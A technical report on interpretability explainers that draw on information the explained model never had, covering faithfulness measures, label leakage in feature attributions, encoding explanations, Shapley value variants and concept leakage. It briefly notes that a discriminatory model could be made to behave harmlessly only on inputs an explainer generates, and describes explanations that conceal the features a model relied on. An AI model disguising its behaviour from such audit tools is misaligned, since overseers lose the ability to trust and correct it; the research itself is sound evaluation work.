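# Interpretability tools that use information the explained model never had

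## What the model had and what the explainer was given

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Finding out why a network flagged a scan or turned down a loan therefore requires a separate tool. Some tools shade the parts of an image that mattered most, and others write an explanation in English. Many of them use material that the network never had, such as the correct answer, a caption, a doctor's notes or the general knowledge of a second language model. An explanation built from such material can describe the world correctly but be wrong about the network, and it will usually sound right because of the facts it gets right.

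The *explained model* is the model whose behaviour or internal state someone wants to explain. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a neural network holds at one layer and position while it processes an input. The *explainer* is the whole pipeline that produces the explanation, including any second model, dataset, label or text. *Outside information* is anything the explainer uses that was not available to the explained model when it produced its output. In everyday usage, the explainer is only the algorithm, such as one that draws a heat map. This report uses the broader definition because outside information often comes from a dataset or prompt that people don't usually think of as part of the tool.

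### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader and *faithful* if it describes what the explained model actually computed. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations people wrote. It becomes good at producing the sort of reason a person would give, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the model whose decision it explains. They also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

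An explanation can be more or less faithful to the model's computation. It is shorter than that computation, so it leaves things out, and for some inputs it will be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

They also argue that human judges should not score faithfulness, because a judge who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor should researchers score it against correct answers, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. To show how a useful explanation can still be false, they describe a fictional explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights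 tell them when to trust the model, but every highlight misstates what the model relied on. Such an explainer would need to know whether the model's answer was correct, which is information the model didn't have.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still draws this distinction in much the same terms and warns that persuasive explanations can hide a language model's reliance on spurious correlations.

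Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. One common measure, sufficiency, keeps only the words that an explanation highlights and checks whether the model's score for its answer stays high. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those words and checks whether the score falls. Suppose a classifier marks a film review as negative whenever it contains "not good" or "never funny", and a review contains both. Highlighting "not good" does well on sufficiency, because those two words alone produce the verdict, but badly on comprehensiveness, because "never funny" remains after the deletion. Highlighting just "not" and "never" gives the opposite result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can arise between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, which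 compares the change in score that an explanation predicts with the change that occurs. They trace the conflict to choices that the definition of faithfulness leaves open: which altered inputs to compare, which change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They advise justifying those choices by how the explanation will be used, for instance in the notices in which American lenders must by law give their main reasons for refusing credit.

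When an explanation uses outside information, it is usually enough to ask the coarser question of whether the thing it names affects the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, similarly restated faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality to the model.

### An explanation as a function of four things

Write the explained model as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *f*(*x*), and write *h* for its internal state, the activations it computes on the way. The explanation is then

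*e* = *E*(*x*, *h*, *y*, *s*),

where *E* is the explainer and *s* is the outside information. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use a simpler formula, in which the explanation is a function of the trained model and nothing else. They argue from it that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model tells a scientist only how the model works, because neither accuracy nor faithfulness takes the structure of the phenomenon as an input. With *s* in the formula the opposite mistake becomes possible too, and facts about the world can pass for facts about the model.

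What belongs in *s* depends on the model and the point in time. A language model's weights hold what it learned in training, so that information counts as the model's own when it answers a question. Many explainers also run *f* on altered inputs. The outputs of those runs are the model's own behaviour, but the explainer chooses what replaces a deleted word or a blanked-out patch, so that choice belongs in *s*.

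In a hypothetical case, a classifier receives only the pixels of a chest X-ray and outputs "pneumonia". It responds to a small tag that one hospital places in the corner of its images. That hospital treats many pneumonia patients, so the tag was correlated with the disease in the training data. The explainer receives the image, the activations and the output, but also the radiologist's report on the patient. It outputs "consolidation in the left lower lobe", meaning that lung tissue there has filled with fluid instead of air. The patient does have this consolidation, but it isn't why the classifier output "pneumonia". The classifier would have given the same output for a healthy lung with the same tag.

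A doctor who checks this explanation against the scan will find that the two agree. But as Oh and Jin point out, comparing an explanation with outside annotations tests it only if the model already tracks the world, and this model does not. A better check is to change the report so that it puts the consolidation in the right upper lobe, while keeping *x*, *h* and *y* the same. If the explanation then names the right upper lobe, its content came from *s*, since nothing about the classifier has changed.

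Some dependence on *s* does no harm. Suppose the explainer had blanked out the image one patch at a time, found that only the corner patch changed the output, and then written "the output depends on the hospital's tag". The classifier has no word for tags, so the explainer needs outside knowledge to name what it found. If it had lacked the word "tag", it might have written "bright marks at the top left", and a reader would have looked at the same pixels. Outside information is harmful when it changes which cause the explanation names, but not when it changes only the wording. It may also suggest a cause, provided that someone then tests the suggestion on the model, for example with mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

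### Real classifiers and the corner of the image

The classifier in the example resembles a real case. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. A network trained to recognise the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the two largest collections, and heat maps for individual images highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images in one of those collections and 1.2% in the other. Ranking images by hospital alone therefore gave a score of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

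In one experiment, the researchers varied this imbalance. A network trained on equal rates of pneumonia from both sources scored 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on images from the third. When the researchers made pneumonia 99 times as common in one source as in the other, the score rose to 0.899 on images from the same two sources and fell to 0.641 on images from the third. The network had learned to use an image's hospital to predict pneumonia, though it may not have relied on the token to identify the hospital, since most regions of an image were enough to do so.

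In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a responsible component inside a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and weights them with units called attention heads. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice the average weight it gave the centre. Painting over the corner text with realistic tissue raised the head's weight on the lungs by a factor of 1.52 in those images and barely changed it in the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call the head an annotation reader in one place and a corner-contrast detector in another. A flat grey patch also attracted the head, as one would expect from a contrast detector but not from an annotation reader.

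It is also unclear whether the head matters to any diagnosis. Switching it off in a classifier fine-tuned on X-rays changed the predicted label for 4.9% of the images with the corner pattern and 5.2% of those without it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same signal. But a classifier that did not use the corner text would give the same result, so the explanation "the model relied on the corner text" would be unproven. Keeping *s* empty, as this analysis did by using no reports or labels, does not ensure that an explanation is faithful.

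### Routes for outside information

| Route | What enters as *s* | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The correct answer for the input | The explanation supports the correct answer, whatever the model relied on |
| Data statistics | Averages, correlations or a reference dataset | A feature gets credit because it correlates with one the model uses |
| Concept annotations | Human marks for which inputs show a named concept | A score with the concept's name carries other information too |
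| Paired text | Captions, reports, human-written explanations | The text describes the input, or gives the reason a person would give |
| Probe training data | Labelled examples for a small classifier that takes activations as input | The classifier picks up information that the model holds and never uses |
| Source text | The passage the explained model was processing | A description of an activation restates the passage |
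| The explainer's own knowledge | What a language model in the pipeline learned in its own training | The explanation contains facts that the explained model does not hold |

Unlike the other entries, the source text was available to the explained model, as its input. It counts as outside information when the explainer is meant to describe what a single activation contains. A network discards information as it processes text, so an explainer that can read the source text can describe something the activation no longer contains.

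One document can give an explainer several kinds of information at once. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, software extracted the labels for the two largest collections from radiologists' written reports. An explainer that receives such a report as paired text therefore also receives the correct answer.

An explainer's access to information the model lacked does not prove that the information made its explanations worse. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tested four set-ups of networks that give both an answer and a written explanation. In two of them the network writes the explanation to fit a label, and in at least one of those two it receives the correct label during training. The test inserts words that change the answer, then checks whether the new explanation mentions them. For example, changing "a tall person in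 a suit" to "a tall person in a blue suit" turned one answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the explanation mentioned only height. In the worst combination of dataset and set-up, the test found such omissions in 59% of the items. The four set-ups had similar results, with no consistent ranking, so exposure to correct labels in training cannot be the main reason for the failures.

### Mutual information

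The mutual information between two variables measures, usually in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the variables are independent and positive when they have any statistical dependence, whether or not one causes the other.

The conditional mutual information *I*(*e*; *s* | *x*, *h*, *y*) measures how much the explanation *e* depends on the outside information *s* when *x*, *h* and *y* are known. It is zero if the outside information had no influence on the explanation. A positive value shows that there was an influence, but not whether *s* supplied a word or a cause. The measure also detects only information that varies. A language model that writes explanations has the same background knowledge for every input, so researchers have to change the language model to detect what that knowledge contributes.

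An explanation can be poor even when the explainer has plenty of information about the model. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg examined systems that first highlight some words of a text and then decide from those words alone. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlighted words. On a news task with four categories, it guessed the system's decision 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, but in a form that no reader would take for a reason. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object on similar grounds to a method in which one language model turns an activation into text and another rebuilds the activation from the text. They argue that a description can be enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what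 the activation does.

### Two opposite meanings of "privileged information"

Researchers already use "privileged information", an otherwise natural name for outside information, in two opposite senses. In the older sense, from the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik, it means extra data that a learner receives in training but not afterwards. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, replace the usual training pairs (*x*, *y*) with triplets (*x*, *x*\*, *y*), where *x* might be a biopsy image and *x*\* a pathologist's written impression of it. The trained classifier uses only the image, because surgeons in the middle of an operation have no time to consult a pathologist. The aim is to learn from fewer examples. In the ideal case, 320 could be enough instead of 100,000.

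"Privileged information" still has this meaning in recent work. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model in two roles, as a teacher that receives information from a stronger model's recorded actions and as a student that has to manage without it. A model trained with privileged information has learned something from it, so an explanation of the biopsy classifier in a pathologist's terms could well be faithful. The report on a new patient would still be outside information, because the classifier never received it.

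*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "privileged information" from philosophical work on self-knowledge. It means information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. An explainer that opens up a model ought to provide this kind of information, but in the paper's experiments, language models that put another model's activations into words often failed to do so. Vapnik's privileged information, by contrast, is something the model in use lacks, and an explainer that draws on it may describe what the model never computed.

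## Feature attributions computed from the correct label or the data distribution

Researchers tend to run explainers on data with known labels, so the correct label is often available to the explainer. Many explainers also use the statistics of a whole dataset to explain a single output. Both practices are common in *feature attribution*, which scores each part, or feature, of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Features may be pixels, words or table entries such as age and income. Readers usually see the scores as a heat map, a bar chart or a short list of the most important features.

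A network that takes 784 pixels cannot run on 783, so an explainer that measures one pixel's contribution has to replace that pixel with something. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare the main methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions about the replacement. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features identically.

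### Attributions made with the correct label

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, which are among the most widely used methods, explain one class at a time. For a chest X-ray, they can show which regions raise the score for "pneumonia" or which raise the score for "healthy", and the two maps differ, so someone has to choose the class. Researchers with a labelled test set can choose the correct one, but the explanation then uses a label that the model never had.

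Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that an attribution made this way can predict the correct label better than all the features together. Write *t* for the correct label, *F*(*t* | *x*) for its probability given the features *x*, and top(*x*, *t*) for the features that the attribution ranks highest when the explainer knows *t*. Their Lemma 1 states that for some attribution method, some data distribution and some number of top features,

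E[log *F*(*t* | top(*x*, *t*))] > E[log *F*(*t* | *x*)].

Each side is the average log-probability that a reader would give to the correct label. The reader on the left sees only the top features and ignores why they were selected, while the reader on the right sees every feature. The proof uses a case with two features, one of which never varies. Whenever the informative feature is evidence against the correct label, the explainer shows the constant one instead.

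An example with two features shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each feature matches it 70% of the time, independently given the label. The explainer shows only one feature, choosing one that matches the correct label if either does.

| Features that match the label | How often | Prediction from both | Prediction from the one shown |
|---|---|---|---|
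| Both | 49% | Right | Right |
| One | 42% | Right half the time | Right |
| Neither | 9% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Overall accuracy | | 70% | 91% |

When the two features disagree, a reader who sees both can only guess. Hiding the feature that points to the wrong answer makes the reader right in all of those cases. The average log-probability also rises from −0.54 to −0.43, which is the inequality in the lemma.

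Every value the reader sees is true. The extra 21 percentage points come from the explainer using the label to choose which value to show. Suppose the explained model just outputs the first feature. For 21% of inputs, the first feature is wrong and the second is right, so the explanation shows the second, which the model never used.

Jethani and colleagues give a hypothetical example from a hospital. A patient's chance of readmission might be 55% based on the full discharge summary. If the explanation leaves out the word "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain, the chance may appear to be 80%. A language model that has the answer before it writes an explanation could likewise leave out contrary evidence.

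An explainer that uses only the input cannot produce this gain on average, because processing the input cannot add information about the label. In the two-feature case, such an explainer would have to guess which of two disagreeing features to show, and accuracy would return to 70%. Explaining the model's predicted class therefore removes the outside information, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion. When the two features disagree, the true probability of each label is 50%, but a reader who sees only one feature will give the label it indicates a probability of 70%. Jethani and colleagues prove that attributions for the predicted class can overstate that class's probability in this way.

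One study looked for leakage in seven methods that explain one class at a time, using electrocardiograms, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. When given the correct labels, many of the methods selected features from which a separate evaluation model predicted the label better than it did from the full input. Errors in the evaluation model could have caused some of this excess. To estimate how much, the study also tested two methods that never receive the label, so the features they select cannot truly predict it better than the full input does. Those features appeared to do so only slightly, and by less than the features from the methods given the label, which suggests that most of the excess was leakage.

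The choice of which class to explain does not leak the correct label if it is the same for every input. For example, a chemist might ask which parts of each molecule raise a model's score for "stops bacterial growth". Because the chemist asks this about every molecule, the choice of class gives no information about whether a particular molecule stops growth.

### Answers hidden in the choice of features

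An explainer can also convey the label without receiving it as an input, if it learned to predict the label during training. Some explainers consist of two networks. A *selector* takes the whole input and picks a few features. A *predictor* receives only those features, with the rest blanked out, and predicts the label. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions from few features, on the assumption that the selected features will be the ones that matter.

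*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) shows that two such methods, L2X and INVASE, can meet this goal while selecting meaningless features. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the selector can identify a 7 from the full image and then keep the same single pixel for every 7. The predictor learns that this position means "7" and ignores the pixel's value. The paper proves that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimum of joint training with a penalty on the number of selected features is a selector that picks at most one feature per input.

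Training the selector and predictor jointly can also hide features that determine which other features matter. In a patient with chest pain, a troponin blood test indicates whether the heart is injured. If it is, a heart scan may best predict whether the patient will survive, and if it isn't, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to pass on, and leave out the result itself. The predictor can then infer the result from which image it receives, but a doctor who reads the explanation would conclude that troponin played no part.

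This training can use either the correct labels or the outputs of the model being explained. The hidden answer is information from outside that model only when the labels are the correct ones. But even when they are the model's own outputs, a meaningless pixel doesn't reveal the model's reasons.

To detect the problem, Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X, which trains a new predictor on inputs with each feature removed at random with probability one half. Because the pattern of missing features is random, it carries no information about the label, and the new predictor can learn only from the values that remain. Researchers then give this predictor the features that the selector chose. If accuracy falls sharply, the original predictor must have been relying on which features were missing. REAL-X, from the same paper, prevents the problem by first training its predictor on random patterns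 and then training the selector to choose features for that predictor.

The researchers compared these methods on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They included BASE-X, a control that differs from REAL-X only in being trained jointly. A model given every pixel was right 97.8% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
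| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy using one pixel per image. Under EVAL-X, accuracy from that pixel was little better than guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, evaluating with EVAL-X lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X.

REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its training closely resembles the test. As a separate check, two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X and 3.57 for L2X. But the radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

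Similar leaks affect tests of ordinary heat maps. One common test removes the pixels ranked most important and retrains a classifier on the rest, but the classifier can learn the correct label from the shape of the removed region. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that standard pixel insertion and deletion tests can leak information in the same way, and adds a test called ROAD, designed to reduce the leak.

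### A formal definition of encoding

EVAL-X can miss encoding in explanations designed to evade it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews built only from the predicted label and statistics on which words accompany each label. These explanations contained no information about how the model had reached its predictions. With ten words per review, they still reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to avoid being flagged as encoded.

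Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave encoding the definition that earlier work lacked. An explanation conveys the values of some features and also the fact that the explainer selected them. The explainer is *encoding* if, for some explanations it actually produces, the selection still carries information about the label once the values are known. Formally, the label *t* and the event "the explainer selected the set *S*" are dependent given the values *x*ₛ. In their introductory example, an explainer shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither value is relevant to the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the likely diagnosis from which feature is shown.

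They also analyse a case with three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. When *c* is 1, the label matches *a* 90% of the time. When *c* is 0, it matches *b* 90% of the time. An explainer shows *a* if *c* is 1 and *b* otherwise, and never shows *c*. A reader who sees only the value of *a* should expect the label to match it 70% of the time, because *a* is irrelevant half the time. A reader who also knows why the explainer chose *a* should expect 90%, because the choice reveals that *c* is 1.

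EVAL-X gives its best possible score only to explanations that do not encode. But people often want short explanations, and if the explainer may show only one bit here, no explanation can reach that score. The encoding explanation then scores −0.44, higher than the −0.61 for an explainer that always shows *a* and does not encode. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is proportional to the conditional mutual information between the label and the selection, given the values shown, which is zero only if the explanation does not encode. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one if the penalty is weighted heavily enough, though in practice both parts of the score depend on learned models that can be wrong.

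Puli and colleagues qualified the earlier success of REAL-X by testing it on images cut into four patches, where the colour of one patch determined whether an upper or a lower photograph decided the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the deciding photograph, not the colour patch, for every image in the dataset. Training the predictor separately therefore did not prevent encoding under that limit.

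Language models can also produce encoding explanations. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The prompt told the model to select every word it had based its judgment on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The explanations' STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below this task's cutoff of −0.69 for encoding explanations.

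In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg had already described a broader problem, *Trojan* explanations, which carry information in a way that the reader does not expect. The information could be in the position of the highlights, or in an arbitrary code such as highlighting commas for one class and full stops for another. To test for such codes, they counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the text that three systems highlighted, and trained a classifier to guess each system's decision from those counts. On news articles in four categories, the classifier was right 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 41% when it used counts from the whole article. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove the systems used the counts. One of the three, FRESH, trains its selector and predictor separately, and its highlights still gave the classifier an advantage.

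Their definition depends on what a reader expects, so no formula can test for every Trojan. They also describe selectors that base a decision on one word and highlight another. In their example, a reviewer liked a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was short. A selector trained to imitate human highlighting might base its decision on the word "Iran" but highlight "disappointed", which would make a prejudiced decision look reasonable.

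### Random replacements for missing features

Jointly trained selectors are still used, and they still pass information to the predictor through their choice of which features to remove. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) traces this problem to the fixed value, usually zero, that replaces a missing feature. Suppose that temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. The selector can remove the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". The explanation will then omit temperature on all those days, with no loss of accuracy.

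Ellinson and colleagues prove that a pair of networks can wrongly leave out such a *switch feature* at least as often as its most common condition occurs. In their tests the two conditions were equally common, so the pair could omit the feature half the time. INVASE identified it for about 51% of inputs, L2X for about 58%, and REAL-X for all of them. Restoring the missing switch feature to INVASE's explanations raised the share of relevant features found from 83–90% to more than 99%, so the leak explained almost all of INVASE's errors of omission.

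Their own method, Hide&Seek, replaces missing features with random draws from the data. To exploit these replacements, a predictor would have to learn which combinations of values are unnatural. Hide&Seek found the switch feature every time in the median run, and more than 99.4% of the time on average when the features were strongly correlated. It also trained in seconds, while REAL-X took over a minute and INVASE more than an hour. On credit-card records with artificial labels, Hide&Seek did best on the three rules that contained a switch, but on one rule without a switch it scored 67 out of 100 for overall selection accuracy, while INVASE scored 100.

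Random draws introduce another kind of outside information, the distribution of the data. In theory, each drawn value should be plausible given the features that remain, so a replacement income should be plausible for the person's age. Ellinson and colleagues draw each value separately because that is easier. In the most popular family of attribution methods, the choice between these two ways of drawing values can determine whether a feature that the model ignores gets any credit.

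### Shapley values and an unused feature

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a model, imagine revealing the features one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For *d* features,

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

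where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

The formula does not determine what to assume about the unknown features. *Observational* Shapley values, also called conditional, use the values that tend to accompany the known ones in the data:

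*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ ].

*Interventional* Shapley values, also called marginal, hold the known features fixed and draw the others as if there were no connection between them:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ) ],

where *r* stands for the remaining features and *X*ᵣ follows its overall distribution.

Suppose a model outputs its first feature and does not use its second, so *f* = *x*₁. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1.

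| Known features | Observational *v* | Interventional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the observational version, learning that *x*₂ is 1 raises the expected value of *x*₁ to 0.8. So *x*₂, which the model doesn't use, gets ½ × [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4, and *x*₁ gets the other 0.6. In the interventional version, *x*₂ doesn't change the expected value of *x*₁, so *x*₂ gets 0 and *x*₁ gets 1. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) derives the general result for a linear model. If the model multiplies the feature it uses by β, and that feature's expected value is α times the unused one, the unused feature gets ½αβ times its own value.

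The 0.4 comes entirely from the data. If the correlation were 0.2, *x*₂ would get 0.1, even though the model, the input and the output stayed the same. Interventional values also depend on the data, because they compare *x*₁ with its average. In a population where *x*₁ averaged 1, an *x*₁ of 1 would get an attribution of zero. But the interventional value of a feature that cannot change the output is always zero.

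In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in an American health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input. When they included it in the explanation, observational Shapley values assigned it some of the credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

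### Being true to the data

Chen and colleagues do not regard this as an error. They argue that interventional values are true to the model, observational values are true to the data, and the choice should depend on the purpose. For a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused them, they recommend interventional values. In a test on loan records, they replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their average values, in the order the explanation ranked them. Interventional rankings reduced the predicted risk of default much more than observational ones. But the design of the test favours interventional values, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how far the score moves when the feature is set to its average.

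Chen and colleagues' case for observational values comes from biology. They used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A model fitted to use few inputs tends to rely on one gene from a correlated group, which may be the wrong one. Observational values spread credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But the researchers got a similar benefit by fitting a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, and explaining it with interventional values. This took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for observational values took six hours. It may therefore be better to account for correlations in the model than in its explanation, even when the aim is to learn about the world.

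The phrase "true to the data" is also too strong. *FADO* (2026) points out that both versions explain a fitted model's predictions and do not identify the causes that produced the data. An observational value can lead a biologist to genes that are active alongside the causal ones, but it cannot distinguish those genes from the causal ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest another use, detecting whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers removed, though they concede that simpler checks of correlation could do this as well. This use also risks false alarms. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes an audit in which a classifier tries to predict a person's group from the Shapley values of the model's decision. If it succeeds, the audit concludes that the model treats the groups differently. Suppose a model scores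 people on income alone, and income does not differ between men and women, but working hours correlate with both income and sex. Observational values would give working hours some credit, which would differ on average between men and women, so the audit could wrongly conclude that the model treats them differently. Interventional values would give working hours no credit, and the audit would find no difference.

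### Unrealistic inputs

A weakness of interventional values is that they ignore the connections between features, so they can combine the waist measurement of a very heavy person with the body mass index of a very thin one. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for observational Shapley values, objects that a model's output for such a combination has little practical meaning because the training data contained nothing like it.

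Inputs that never occur in real data can greatly change a model's attributions. Suppose two features are always equal in real data, both 1 or both −1 with equal probability. A model outputs *x*₁, except that it outputs 100 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is −1. That exception never applies to a real input. But for the input *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the interventional values are 25.75 for *x*₁ and −24.75 for *x*₂. Without the exception, they would be 1 and 0. Both pairs of values correctly describe their model's function, but the first pair includes the effect of a part that no real input reaches. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues note that unrealistic inputs also make explanations easier to attack. Someone who wanted to disguise a discriminatory model could make it behave harmlessly on feature combinations that occur only when an explainer is run.

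Observational values avoid these inputs, but they can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In the same example, they give each feature 0.5 whether or not the model uses *x*₂. Interventional values are the better starting point for finding what affects the model's output, though users should check whether the inputs behind them could occur. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used software packages compute the interventional version.

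Heskes and colleagues propose a third version, based on causes in the world. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, on an autumn day and a winter day that both reach 13 °C. Interventional values are the same for both predictions. *Causal Shapley values* give some credit to the season, because it affects the temperature, and so reflect that 13 °C is warm for winter. Calculating them requires knowledge from outside the model about which features cause which. The result could help someone plan a rental business, but it would credit the season for the output of a model that never received the season as an input.

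None of these versions has been shown to help people make better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight forms of Shapley value, including interventional and observational ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. No form made the reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident.

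## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

A heat map or a list of important features leaves the reader to work out what information the model took from those features. *Concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are meant to remove that work. They score an input for concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", then predict from the scores, so the explanation is part of the model's own computation. But the names come from outside the model, and a score can carry information that its name does not describe.

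### From a photograph to named scores to a species

Many experiments use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, usually with 112 marked attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. A concept bottleneck model for CUB works in two steps:

1. A *concept encoder* *g* turns the photograph *x* into a list of scores *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), one per concept. Each score estimates the probability that the concept is present.
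2. A *label predictor* *f* turns the scores into a species, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). It is usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

Because the second step is only a weighted sum, anyone can read off how much each concept contributed. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) does this for a photograph that a model correctly identified as a rose-breasted grosbeak. The strongest evidence was that the belly and breast did not have a solid pattern and that the breast was multi-coloured.

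Training uses triplets (*x*, *c*, *y*), where *c* lists the true concepts as zeros and ones and *y* is the species. A concept loss penalises wrong concept scores, and a task loss penalises wrong species predictions. *Joint* training minimises both losses at the same time. *Sequential* training trains the encoder first, then trains the predictor on the encoder's scores, while *independent* training trains the predictor on the true concepts *c*. A model is *soft* if its predictor receives probabilities such as 0.7, and *hard* if it receives only zeros and ones.

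The annotations *c* are outside information, since a finished model receives only the photograph. They do no harm if they only supply the right name for what a score measures, but this can fail in two ways. In *concept leakage*, the score for "black wings" may track black wings well, but it also carries information about the species that its name does not convey. In a *mismatch*, the detector was trained on other data and its score does not track black wings in the current photographs, so the explanation names something that the model does not represent.

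### Two species with the same concepts

Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, which are equally common, and its only concept is "black wings". Both species have black wings, so the true concept is always 1, and nobody could use it to do better than guess. A soft, jointly trained model gives every crow a score of 0.9 and every raven a score of 0.7. Its predictor then calculates the probability of a crow as

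σ(100 × (*ĉ* − 0.8)),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The result is above 99.99% for a crow and below 0.01% for a raven, so the model is always right.

Its concept scores also look perfect, because 0.9 and 0.7 are both above 0.5 and the wings are black. But some other feature, perhaps the shape of the tail, determined which of the two scores appeared, and the explanation leaves that feature out. A reader who sees "black wings: 0.7" will probably think, wrongly, that the model was slightly less sure about the wings.

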